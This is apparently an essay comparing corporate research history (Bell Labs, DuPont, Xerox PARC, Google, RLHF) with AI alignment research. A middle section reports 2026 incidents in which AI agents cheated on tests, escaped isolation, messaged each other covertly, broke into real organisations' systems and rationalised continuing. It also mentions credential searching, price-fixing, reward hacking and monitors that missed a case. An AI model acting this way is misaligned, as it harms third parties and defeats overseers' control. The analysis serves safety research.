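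Within weeks Shockley had worked out a different design, the junction transistor. Huff (2000) dates this work from 24 December 1947 to 23 January 1948. The important events in this design happened inside the crystal instead of at two delicate contacts, which made it easier to understand and eventually to manufacture.

Manufacturing transistors raised new scientific problems. Early transistors varied widely, and Jack Morton, who led their development, recalled that slamming a door could change how one performed. The chemist Gordon Teal believed transistors needed large single crystals, free of internal boundaries. His managers at first saw little need for the crystals, and he did much of the work at night. William Pfann then found a way to purify germanium by passing a narrow molten zone along a bar, which swept the impurities to one end. Transistors entered the telephone network in 1952,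 but Bell did not open its first large electronic exchange until 1965, about thirty years after Kelly asked for electronic switches.

### A science of preventing failure

Equipment failures also gave Bell's researchers problems to study. Western Electric's factory made telephone parts in huge numbers, and some were always defective. Managers needed to know whether a day with many defects meant that something had gone wrong or was only chance. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist who inspected products for the company, sent his manager a short memo with a new kind of chart for telling the difference.

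Shewhart's method compares each day's result with the range that chance alone would produce. If workers inspect n parts a day and a share p is normally defective, he would set the limits at

**np ± 3√(np(1 − p))**

If 10 percent of 100 parts a day are normally defective, the average is 10 defective parts and the limits are 10 ± 3 × 3, or 1 and 19. A day with 16 defective parts is probably bad luck, and a manager who adjusts the machines in response may make them worse. A day with 22 is a good reason to look for a cause, such as a worn tool or a poor batch of metal. If nothing has changed, chance produces a result outside the limits only a few times in a thousand days.

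Shewhart moved to Bell Labs when it opened and developed the method into a general theory of quality, which he published as a book in 1931. His colleagues worked out how many items to inspect from a batch and how to estimate the life of a part from tests. Factories of every kind could use the results.

Undersea cables needed still more care. The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, relied on about 300 vacuum tubes on the sea floor, and the failure of any one could interrupt service. If each tube had a 99 percent chance of lasting twenty years, the chance that all 300 would last was only about 5 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent meant that no more than about one tube in 2,800 could fail in that time. Bell's engineers therefore chose an old design they had tested for years instead of newer tubes that performed better. The cable stayed in service until 1978.

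Repairs at sea were so expensive that AT&T had a strong reason to pay for this work. Shewhart's chart, however, works only when someone has decided what counts as a defect and there are enough defects to count. It cannot reveal a fault that a factory's inspectors never thought to look for.

### DuPont's search for another nylon

DuPont's experience after nylon suggests that more basic research does not necessarily bring more successes like it. In 1930, two years into Wallace Carothers's open-ended study of long-chain molecules, his assistant Julian Hill drew a strong, silky fibre from one of them, but it melted at too low a temperature for clothing, and Carothers moved on to other questions. Elmer Bolton, the new head of chemical research, wanted something the company could sell, and in 1934 he urged Carothers to try fibres again. Early the next year the group made the material that became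 nylon. DuPont's engineers then needed almost five years to learn how to produce it in quantity.

The executives who expanded DuPont's research after the war hoped to find "new nylons". David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith argue in *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), their history of the company's research, that these executives remembered the freedom Carothers had enjoyed but gave too little credit to the engineers and to Bolton's insistence on a usable fibre.

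The later products were often good chemistry, but few came close to nylon's profits. DuPont launched Corfam, an artificial leather for shoes, in the 1960s and gave it up in 1971 after losing roughly $100 million. Shoppers found the shoes stiff, and cheaper plastics undercut Corfam. In 1965, when DuPont wanted a material for lighter tyres, Stephanie Kwolek discovered the extremely strong fibre that became Kevlar. Tyre makers mostly chose steel, and DuPont spent many years and several hundred million dollars developing Kevlar and finding other uses for it.

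Both products had a practical aim, so a lack of applied goals can't be the whole explanation. In Pierce's terms, nobody outside DuPont was anxious to have them. Nylon had also been an easier target, because it competed with expensive silk when chemists had barely explored synthetic fibres. By the 1960s, a new fibre had to beat existing products that included nylon.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 AI developers suddenly had urgent problems of their own. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to keep most of them cut off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models, mainly trying to cheat on the test, got around those controls and exchanged messages through a shared server.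 They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it eventually found four incidents, each involving one agent working alone. The instructions said that its Claude models had no internet access, but the tests, which an outside partner had built, were mistakenly connected to it. The models broke into the systems of real organisations while attempting exercises against fictional ones.

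Both companies studied why this happened. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents given a task that seemed impossible kept going and took greater risks. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to keep within their permissions during long tasks.

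Anthropic first concluded that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

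The incidents also led to more general research, much as Shockley's failed amplifier did. Anthropic suspected that models learn such behaviour when cheating is rewarded during training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its enclosure and attacked other systems. The version from before this training behaved much less harmfully in the same simulations.

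That experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can cause serious misbehaviour, but it does not prove that cheating caused the incidents. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Claude Mythos 5's reasoning and did not find one. This line of research began before the break-ins. In April 2026, three months earlier, Anthropic had frozen its training tasks for about a month to repair them, and found problems in more than 10 percent. The incidents made an existing concern more urgent and provided realistic cases to test.

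They also exposed the kind of gap that Bell's systems engineers were meant to fill. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages for each other. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how important those messages were. They had the shared server rebuilt and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were exchanging messages again.

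### AI agents as alignment researchers

Researchers can now measure many common alignment failures, much as Shewhart counted defective parts. A benchmark, or standard test, can measure how often a model lies under pressure or flatters its user. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used such measures to test whether AI agents could reduce ten of these failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, in small models that anyone can download.

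For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

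The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed:

**closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)**

A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent but the geometric mean is only 40 percent.

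The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also improved results on unseen benchmarks and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

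Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and could learn from each result, while the people submitted an idea and could not revise it. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how well that method works. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best human one.

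The check for damage to the models' other abilities was also fairly weak, because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points on a benchmark. Every winning method passed, even though the models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. A company would probably not accept that much damage in a product.

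Agents are much less impressive when there is no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell a good proposal for safety research from a weaker one. Experienced researchers rated proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The study kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers.

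Guessing would give 50 percent. With 92 comparisons, chance can easily move a result five points in either direction, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing could explain. It did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions, getting 69 percent right. That implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues suspect that in those cases models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question.

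The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues calculated it by picking a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. When they counted only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement rose to 83 percent, but only 50 pairs qualified. Researchers can also agree and be wrong. A panel of physicists in 1946 might well have agreed that a team trying to build an amplifier should not spend a year studying surfaces.

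The two studies suggest that AI can already do a good deal of alignment research once someone has defined the failure and built a way to measure it. It is worse at judging which research is worth doing, which Fisk considered the hard part. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

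### Failures visible today and failures expected later

There is a serious argument that pressure to solve practical problems will lead companies to study the wrong failures. A company can estimate what a known fault costs it, but can only guess at the cost of one that might appear in a much more capable system several years from now. Managers who must justify their spending will therefore tend to fund work on the known fault, and cheap AI researchers may strengthen this tendency by making progress on measurable failures much less expensive.

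The response to the break-ins partly supports this argument. Anthropic says its tests before release did not anticipate these incidents, though they now cover them. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. OpenAI likewise warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Chen and colleagues point out that an unknown or very rare failure has no benchmark, so their agents would have nothing to improve. Failures that emerge only over days of work would also be slow and expensive to study.

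Pressure to solve practical problems can extend to future needs, as it did at Bell Labs. Kelly wanted to replace relays long before the network had reached their limits. But he could predict fairly well that people would make more calls and that mechanical switches would wear out, whereas nobody can predict as confidently how a future model will misbehave.

Companies do pay for some research on problems their customers do not have yet. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concerns how people could supervise models smarter than themselves. In the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on the same substitute problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had used, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers. The researchers had chosen a problem about future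 models, but the agents could work on it only because someone had turned it into an experiment with a score. No one yet knows whether a weak model supervising a stronger one is a good enough imitation of people supervising a superhuman system.

Many researchers would reply that today's failures are early forms of later ones, so fixing them also helps prepare for those. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had studied, in a controlled setting, how a model that exploits minor loopholes in its training could go on to more worrying behaviour. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern. Anthropic had already described milder cases of both problems it identified, biased reasoning and recklessness. For example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' passwords and other credentials. Anthropic considers the break-ins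 more severe but not a new kind of failure.

This reply is right about the kind of failure but less convincing about its severity. Anthropic knew about the milder cases, but its tests had not indicated that a model would go so far. After the incidents, it built a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 case. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. That is an improvement on a failure the researchers now know how to look for, although the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

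Some later failures may also have no early form that anyone can recognise. A model that misbehaves only when it can avoid detection would look well behaved for as long as its overseers could catch it. Claude never tried to hide its actions in the four incidents, so they give researchers little practice at catching a model that would. Even so, Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as one where nothing real was at stake. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment methods, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". He expects to need new techniques, such as examining what happens inside a model.

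The further researchers pursue the cause of a visible failure, the better it prepares their company for later systems. If OpenAI had only repaired the server that its agents used for messages, the repair would have been of little use against the next model. Research into why agents persist with impossible tasks, or why cheating in training spreads to other behaviour, is more likely to apply to later systems. Bell's managers could let Bardeen and Brattain study surfaces for more than a year because the vacuum tubes they hoped to replace still worked. Alignment researchers may have much less time. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating, and by the end of July it was reporting break-ins by that model's successor.

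## Getting results into the company's own products

Bell Labs' managers, Gertner writes, reserved the word "innovation" for something that the company had designed, manufactured and put to use on a large scale, and that made a product or service cheaper or better. By that standard, the transistor that John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built in December 1947 became an innovation only after manufacturers had put it into hearing aids, military equipment, the telephone network and small radios. Similarly, an alignment method makes no difference to users until a company uses it to train or monitor a released model.

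### Bell's route from the laboratory to the network

At Bell, an invention passed through four groups. Researchers showed that an effect was real and might be useful. Development engineers turned it into a design that would work with the rest of the telephone system, with drawings, tolerances and tests. Western Electric built the tools and made the part in quantity. AT&T's local telephone companies installed and maintained it, and reported what broke. All four groups worked for AT&T or companies it controlled, so a researcher with a good idea did not have to look for a manufacturer or a customer.

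The step from design to factory was often the hardest. A skilled technician could adjust an early transistor by hand until it worked, but a factory had to make thousands that behaved alike. Western Electric's plant in Allentown, Pennsylvania, became the first to manufacture the transistor in 1951, according to IEEE's *Bell Labs Celebrates 100th Anniversary*. That was more than three years after its invention. Researchers learned to think about this step early. When Morris Tanenbaum got his silicon transistor to work one night in 1955, he wrote in his notebook that night that it "should be a cinch to make".

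Mervin Kelly's mixed teams helped shorten the step from research to production. According to Physics Today's *New York Times profiles Bell Labs*, the transistor project included specialists in manufacturing as well as in theory and experiment. Kelly also set up branches of Bell Labs inside Western Electric's plants, where engineers could see which parts of a design caused trouble on the production line. He expected the engineers to learn from the plant's workers as well as instruct them.

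Jack Morton, who led the transistor's development, explained the thinking behind such branches in *Organizing for Innovation* (1971). He thought that two groups that must work together need either a common building or a common boss, but that having both can let one group take over the other. The Bell engineers at Allentown shared a building with the factory but reported to Bell Labs, so the factory could not simply reassign them to its daily emergencies.

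Even with this arrangement, results could take decades to reach the company's products. Some of the delay was technical, because a new switch had to work with millions of older telephones. Some was regulatory, as when the company waited years for radio spectrum and began testing a cellular network in Chicago only in the late 1970s, about thirty years after its engineers had proposed one. AT&T also had a financial reason to wait. Butler found that a monopoly could spread out the introduction of a disruptive invention to ensure an adequate return on it.

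Bell's route was good at delivering what AT&T's managers wanted, but the managers could be wrong about which inventions to stop and which to sell. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, a Bell Labs engineer, built a working answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark found in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) that AT&T's executives kept it off the market because they feared people would use the telephone less if they thought they might be recorded. AT&T made the opposite mistake when it brought the Picturephone, a video telephone of the 1960s, to market, where customers found it expensive and clumsy.

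### The laser printer reaches Xerox's business

IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), based on interviews with people who worked there, reports that Xerox had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products until 1976. Warren Teitelman, one of the researchers, recalled that they had assumed someone would pick up the technology.

The laser printer still became a Xerox product, though slowly. Gary Starkweather, at Xerox's older laboratory in Webster, New York, had the idea of using a laser to write a computer's output onto the drum of a copier, which would then print it like any other copy. His superior doubted that anyone there would listen and arranged for him to move to PARC, where he built a prototype in 1972.

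That year Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, asked for bids on five laser printers. A Xerox executive with a background in finance refused to bid, because the company might lose $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers. Early evidence suggested that printing caused much less wear than copying. In 1974 a few PARC researchers began buying used Xerox copiers and fitting them with lasers, and they supplied several dozen of these printers to universities and other parts of Xerox.

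Also in 1974, a committee at headquarters was about to choose a different technology for the company's computer printers. Jack Goldman, the head of research, commandeered a plane and flew the vice-presidents for planning and marketing to California to see the laser printer working. The committee then chose the laser. Goldman wanted to sell a version based on an existing copier at once, but the company insisted on waiting for a new series, and the printer came out in 1977.

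Xerox's laser printer business depended on one executive commandeering a plane, but according to IEEE Spectrum, its profits repaid the company's investment in PARC's first ten years with interest. Michael Hiltzik later wrote in *Silicon Valley tech innovator PARC celebrates 40th anniversary* (Los Angeles Times) that Xerox made billions from the laser printer.

### Why the Alto did not

PARC's personal computer, the Alto, was working by April 1973, a little over four months after Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building it. By 1976 about 200 were in use at PARC and elsewhere in Xerox. On 18 August 1976, Xerox turned down PARC's proposal for a mass-production version, the Alto III. The following year researchers shipped Altos to a meeting of the company's managers in Florida for an elaborate demonstration. The audience liked it, but no product followed.

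Distance was part of the trouble. PARC's researchers were in California, and the people who decided on products were mostly in New York and Connecticut. Richard Shoup, who worked on computer graphics at PARC, said that the rest of the company thought of PARC's researchers as unwashed eggheads, and that some of the researchers encouraged this. In Morton's terms, PARC and the copier divisions shared neither a building nor a boss below the top of the company. Larry Tesler spent his last year at PARC flying around the country with a portable computer, the Notetaker, trying to get one executive to agree with another, but he never got them into the same room.

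Distance can't explain everything, because Xerox did bring the laser printer to market, and it came from the same lab. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) traces the difference to how Xerox had made its fortune. Its first great product, the 914 copier of 1959, cost about $2,000 to make when typical office copiers sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. Xerox, then a small company called Haloid, leased the machine for $95 a month, including 2,000 copies, and charged 4 cents for each further copy.

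Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. With 20 working days a month, a customer would make 40,000 copies and pay

**$95 + (38,000 × $0.04) = $1,615**

That would cover the machine's manufacturing cost in less than six weeks, before service and other expenses. Revenue rose from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972. Xerox's managers learned to build fast machines, lease them to large organisations through the company's own sales force, and earn more with every page.

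A fast laser printer suited this business because it produced pages, but a personal computer did not, since it was useful even if nobody printed anything. In 1981 Xerox finally released a descendant of the Alto, the Star, and sold it much as it sold copiers. The Star cost $16,995, and a working system for three people cost more than $100,000 with its network and printer. Customers had to buy everything from Xerox. IBM's much less advanced personal computer came out the same year, starting at $1,565, and anyone could write software or make parts for it.

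### The companies that left Xerox

Several researchers took their work elsewhere, which created something close to a natural experiment. Chesbrough identified 35 companies founded in the about twenty years from 1979 to sell technology from Xerox's laboratories. He and Rosenbloom examined six of them to see what happened when people sold PARC's ideas differently.

Robert Metcalfe, who had invented Ethernet with David Boggs, founded 3Com in 1979. Xerox had used Ethernet to connect its own machines. 3Com sold inexpensive cards that connected IBM personal computers, using independent dealers instead of a sales force. Charles Geschke and John Warnock left Xerox in 1983 to found Adobe, after arguing for over a year that Xerox should let other manufacturers use its software for describing printed pages. Robert Adams, the head of Xerox's printing division, could not see how the company would make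 money by giving the software away.

Adobe's founders originally planned to sell complete publishing systems with their own hardware, much as Xerox would have done. Steve Jobs of Apple told them he wanted only the software. They refused at first, but licensing it to makers of computers and printers became their business.

Two of the six companies stayed closer to their original plans and did badly. Metaphor sold a system for searching company databases, bundled with its own hardware. IBM bought the company in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks made electronic whiteboards that people in different cities could share. It tried to sell them through Xerox's sales force, lost tens of millions of dollars and closed in 1997. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom think its technology was as promising as Adobe's.

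In June 2000 the stock market valued 3Com at about $17 billion, Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox itself at about $13 billion. These figures are misleading because technology shares were near the peak of a bubble, and much of 3Com's value came from its majority stake in Palm, a handheld computer maker that had nothing to do with PARC. The six cases are also not typical of the 35, since Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose them for variety, and four had done well.

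Their explanation is persuasive for Adobe, where the same people with the same technology succeeded only after they changed what they sold. It is weaker for the companies that failed, because researchers looking back at a failed company can nearly always find a business model it might have tried. David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, said that his company had to supply everything because in 1982 there were no standard machines or packaged software for its product to run on.

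Xerox did learn from these departures. At first it let people leave without much of a plan, then it dealt with each case separately, and eventually it set up a venture fund to invest in the companies they started. Chesbrough argues in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that a spin-off needs room to experiment to find out what its technology is worth. Xerox profited from giving that room to Documentum, which sold software for managing documents. Documentum's founders spent time with customers, discarded PARC's existing code and wrote a program that ran on computers customers already owned. The company was worth $323 million after its first day on the stock market in 1996, which made Xerox's stake of more than 30 percent worth about $100 million.

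### Whether PARC failed Xerox

In 2011 the New Yorker writer Malcolm Gladwell argued that Xerox had done reasonably well out of PARC, because the laser printer had paid for every other project there many times over. ETHW's *Excerp from Gadwell via Thompson* quotes him as calling the loss of the personal computer "an inevitable tradeoff". He wrote that without the larger idea of the personal computer, Xerox would never have seen the value of the printer. This goes too far, since Starkweather had thought of the printer before he came to PARC, though a printer for text and graphics was more useful to people with Altos, PARC's personal computers.

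Gladwell also thought PARC had plenty of technology but lacked the constraints and careful analysis that lead to successful products. PARC objected that the old story about Apple taking its ideas missed the point of how innovation works today, according to Xconomy's *PARC Fires Back at New Yorker*.

PARC paid for itself, but Xerox missed a chance to take a larger part in the personal computer industry. No one knows how large that part could have been. People who call PARC a failure usually compare Xerox's earnings with those of the whole industry. That standard is unfair, because Xerox would have had to build a business unlike its own and then beat Apple, IBM and Microsoft. The history of Adobe suggests that PARC's research alone would not have earned Xerox the industry's profits.

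### Google and the transformer

Google had a comparable experience with the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) and tested it mainly on translation. Earlier language systems mostly read a sentence one word at a time. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on every other word in the passage, so thousands of processors can work on a text at once and developers can train much larger models.

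Google quickly used transformers where they improved an existing product. By October 2019 it was using one to interpret about a tenth of English-language searches in the United States. It was much slower to release a chatbot. Its researchers had impressive ones by 2020 and 2021, but managers kept them from the public for fear of false or offensive answers. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, urged colleagues to pool their compute to train a single giant model. Google's leaders did not pool compute this way until OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and they declared a "code red". Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

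A chatbot also threatened Google's revenue in a way better search did not, because a person who gets a direct answer sees fewer advertisements. Each answer cost more to produce than an ordinary search. Google's case therefore resembles Xerox's, except that some of Google's delay came from concern about harm. This difference matters for alignment because the competitor that ended the delay also made it commercially riskier to hold back a product over such concerns.

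### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback went from an alignment paper to a mass-market product in about five and a half years. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train systems on goals that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to train the robot.

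OpenAI's researchers soon applied the method to text, first to short passages and then to summaries. In January 2022 they published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The researchers trained it to follow instructions in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
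2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. GPT-3 produced answers to further requests, the reward model scored them, and the training process adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the reward model has to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

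**1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))**

The predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when A leads by one point, and about 95 percent when A leads by three. If the contractor prefers B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Rankings are an efficient way to collect these comparisons, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

The third step needs a restraint. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have ranked, and a model trained hard against it will find strange answers that score well and that nobody would like. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model from the first step. They maximised

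**score − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)**

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a β of zero the model would pursue the score alone, and with a very large β it would hardly change.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The large InstructGPT model invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where it should have relied on a supplied text, but it was no less biased. The third step of its training took about 60 units of compute, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

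OpenAI made these models the default in its paid service for software developers that same month. ChatGPT, released in November, used nearly the same method on conversations, with trainers first writing both sides. OpenAI had several advantages that PARC had lacked. The alignment researchers worked on the model the company was already selling, and many of the requests they used came from its customers. The result improved the existing product without requiring new manufacturing methods or a new way to charge for it.

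The table compares the time from a first working version to the company's own product.

| Result | First working version | In the company's product | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor (Bell) | 1947 | 1952, telephone network | Making the parts alike |
| Laser printer (Xerox) | 1972 | 1977 | Executives' doubts, then waiting for a new copier |
| Alto (Xerox) | 1973 | 1981, as the Star | No place in the copier business |
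| Transformer (Google) | 2017 | 2019, search; 2023, public chatbot | For the chatbot, risk to reputation and advertising |
| Human feedback (OpenAI) | 2017 | 2022 | Language models were not yet good enough |

### What developers have added since

Human approval proved an imperfect training target. People often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised almost anything users said. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened other training signals that kept flattery in check.

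Developers have replaced parts of the method. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model uses written principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, so people no longer have to label each pair. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. OpenAI has also trained models to reason about the text of its safety rules before they answer.

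The largest change came with models that reason at length. Since about 2024, developers have trained them heavily on tasks a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass tests. This avoids human raters' preference for flattery, but a model can earn reward by fooling the checker. Anthropic studied this kind of cheating after its models' break-ins in 2026.

### Safety work that also sells

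Critics say that companies adopt alignment research when it makes their models more useful, and so speed up the race to build stronger ones. Their main example is the success of human feedback. InstructGPT's contractors preferred a small model trained this way to one more than a hundred times its size, which made the method very attractive to any company seeking more capability. ChatGPT then led Google, and investors in the United States and China, to spend far more on large models. Some critics in the AI safety community add that the researchers sped up the race while making models only superficially safe.

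In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano answered that developers would soon have found another way to make language models useful, such as training them on good examples alone, so his work had brought chatbots forward only a little. He also argued that alignment researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study its failures or attempt harder problems. The first claim is plausible, since training on examples was already InstructGPT's first step and improved GPT-3 considerably. But even a small acceleration may have been harmful if it started a race, and nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT.

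The broader charge is that much apparent progress in safety is merely progress in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this on the benchmarks that researchers use to measure safety. It combined many models' results on ordinary tests of ability into one capability score per model, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. Rank correlation compares only the order of the models. If five models are in the same order on both tests except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. Unrelated orders give a value around zero, and a reversed order gives −1.

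Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability and with the compute used in training. These benchmarks included measures of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model were only weakly related to capability. More capable models tended to get worse safety scores for flattery and for knowledge useful for making weapons.

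A company that reports better results on a benchmark from the first group may therefore have achieved them just by training a larger model, without any other work on safety. The study does not show that safety research causes gains in capability, because a correlation across models does not measure the effect of adding a particular method to one of them. The correlations also give little support for the study's conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research, since a good idea can have a poor benchmark.

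A later test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), tried to separate the two properties. Researchers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as mistaken rather than lying. Among 30 models, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest, and many that did well on older tests of truthfulness lied readily under pressure. Safety and capability also diverged in Chen and colleagues' experiment of August 2026, where the AI agents' best methods for reducing such failures made models worse at following detailed instructions.

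Defenders of useful alignment work reply that a method protects people only if developers deploy it. Suppose one method halves the number of harmful answers, and every developer uses it because customers like the result. Another removes 90 percent of them but makes models so slow that developers use it for only a tenth of conversations. If harmful answers are spread evenly across conversations, the first method prevents 50 percent of them and the second prevents 9 percent. This argument is strong for today's products, but weaker if the popular method also speeds the arrival of models whose failures it cannot prevent.

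Companies sometimes adopt safety methods that make a product worse. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested safety classifiers meant to block help with dangerous weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's rules from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by almost a quarter and made it refuse slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with such classifiers that May, under its policy for models that might help someone make a weapon.

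These classifiers guard against misuse by people, and the company could measure both the danger and the cost before release. It cannot measure either for research on supervising much more capable systems, which no current product needs.

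## What reached everyone else: patents, papers and people

AT&T used the transistor to improve its telephone network, while other companies used it to build pocket radios, computers and eventually microchips. Those companies learned the technology from Bell's papers, courses and licences, and from scientists who left Bell. The spread of knowledge matters even more in alignment, because a safety method that stays inside one company does nothing to make its rivals' models safer.

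### How Bell shared the transistor

Bell's scientists published a great deal. Claude Shannon's theory of communication appeared in the company's technical journal in 1948, and any engineer could use it free. Bell was more careful with the transistor, which it kept secret for about six months. It filed for patents in June 1948 and announced the invention within weeks of filing. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain then described it in a physics journal.

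A journal article can explain why a transistor works without explaining how to make one, so Bell also taught other companies (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, 2021). In September 1951 it invited engineers who worked on military equipment to the laboratory. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them.

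Over 30 companies then bought licences. Each paid $25,000 in advance against royalties of 5 percent of the selling price, so it owed nothing more until it had sold $500,000 worth of transistors. Bell cut the rate to 2 percent in 1953. It charged no royalties for use in hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work on them.

AT&T had a political reason to offer generous licences. The government had been suing to split up the company since 1949, and high licence fees would have drawn attention to its market power. Bell's engineers also hoped to benefit. Jack Morton, for example, wanted to learn from what other companies did with the transistor. Internal memos describe a similar hope, but they date from about a decade later, when their writers knew how well the transistor had done.

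Jack Kilby took Bell's course for his employer, Centralab, and later became one of the inventors of the integrated circuit. Sony, then a small company struggling to stay in business, took a licence in 1953. By 1957 it had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.

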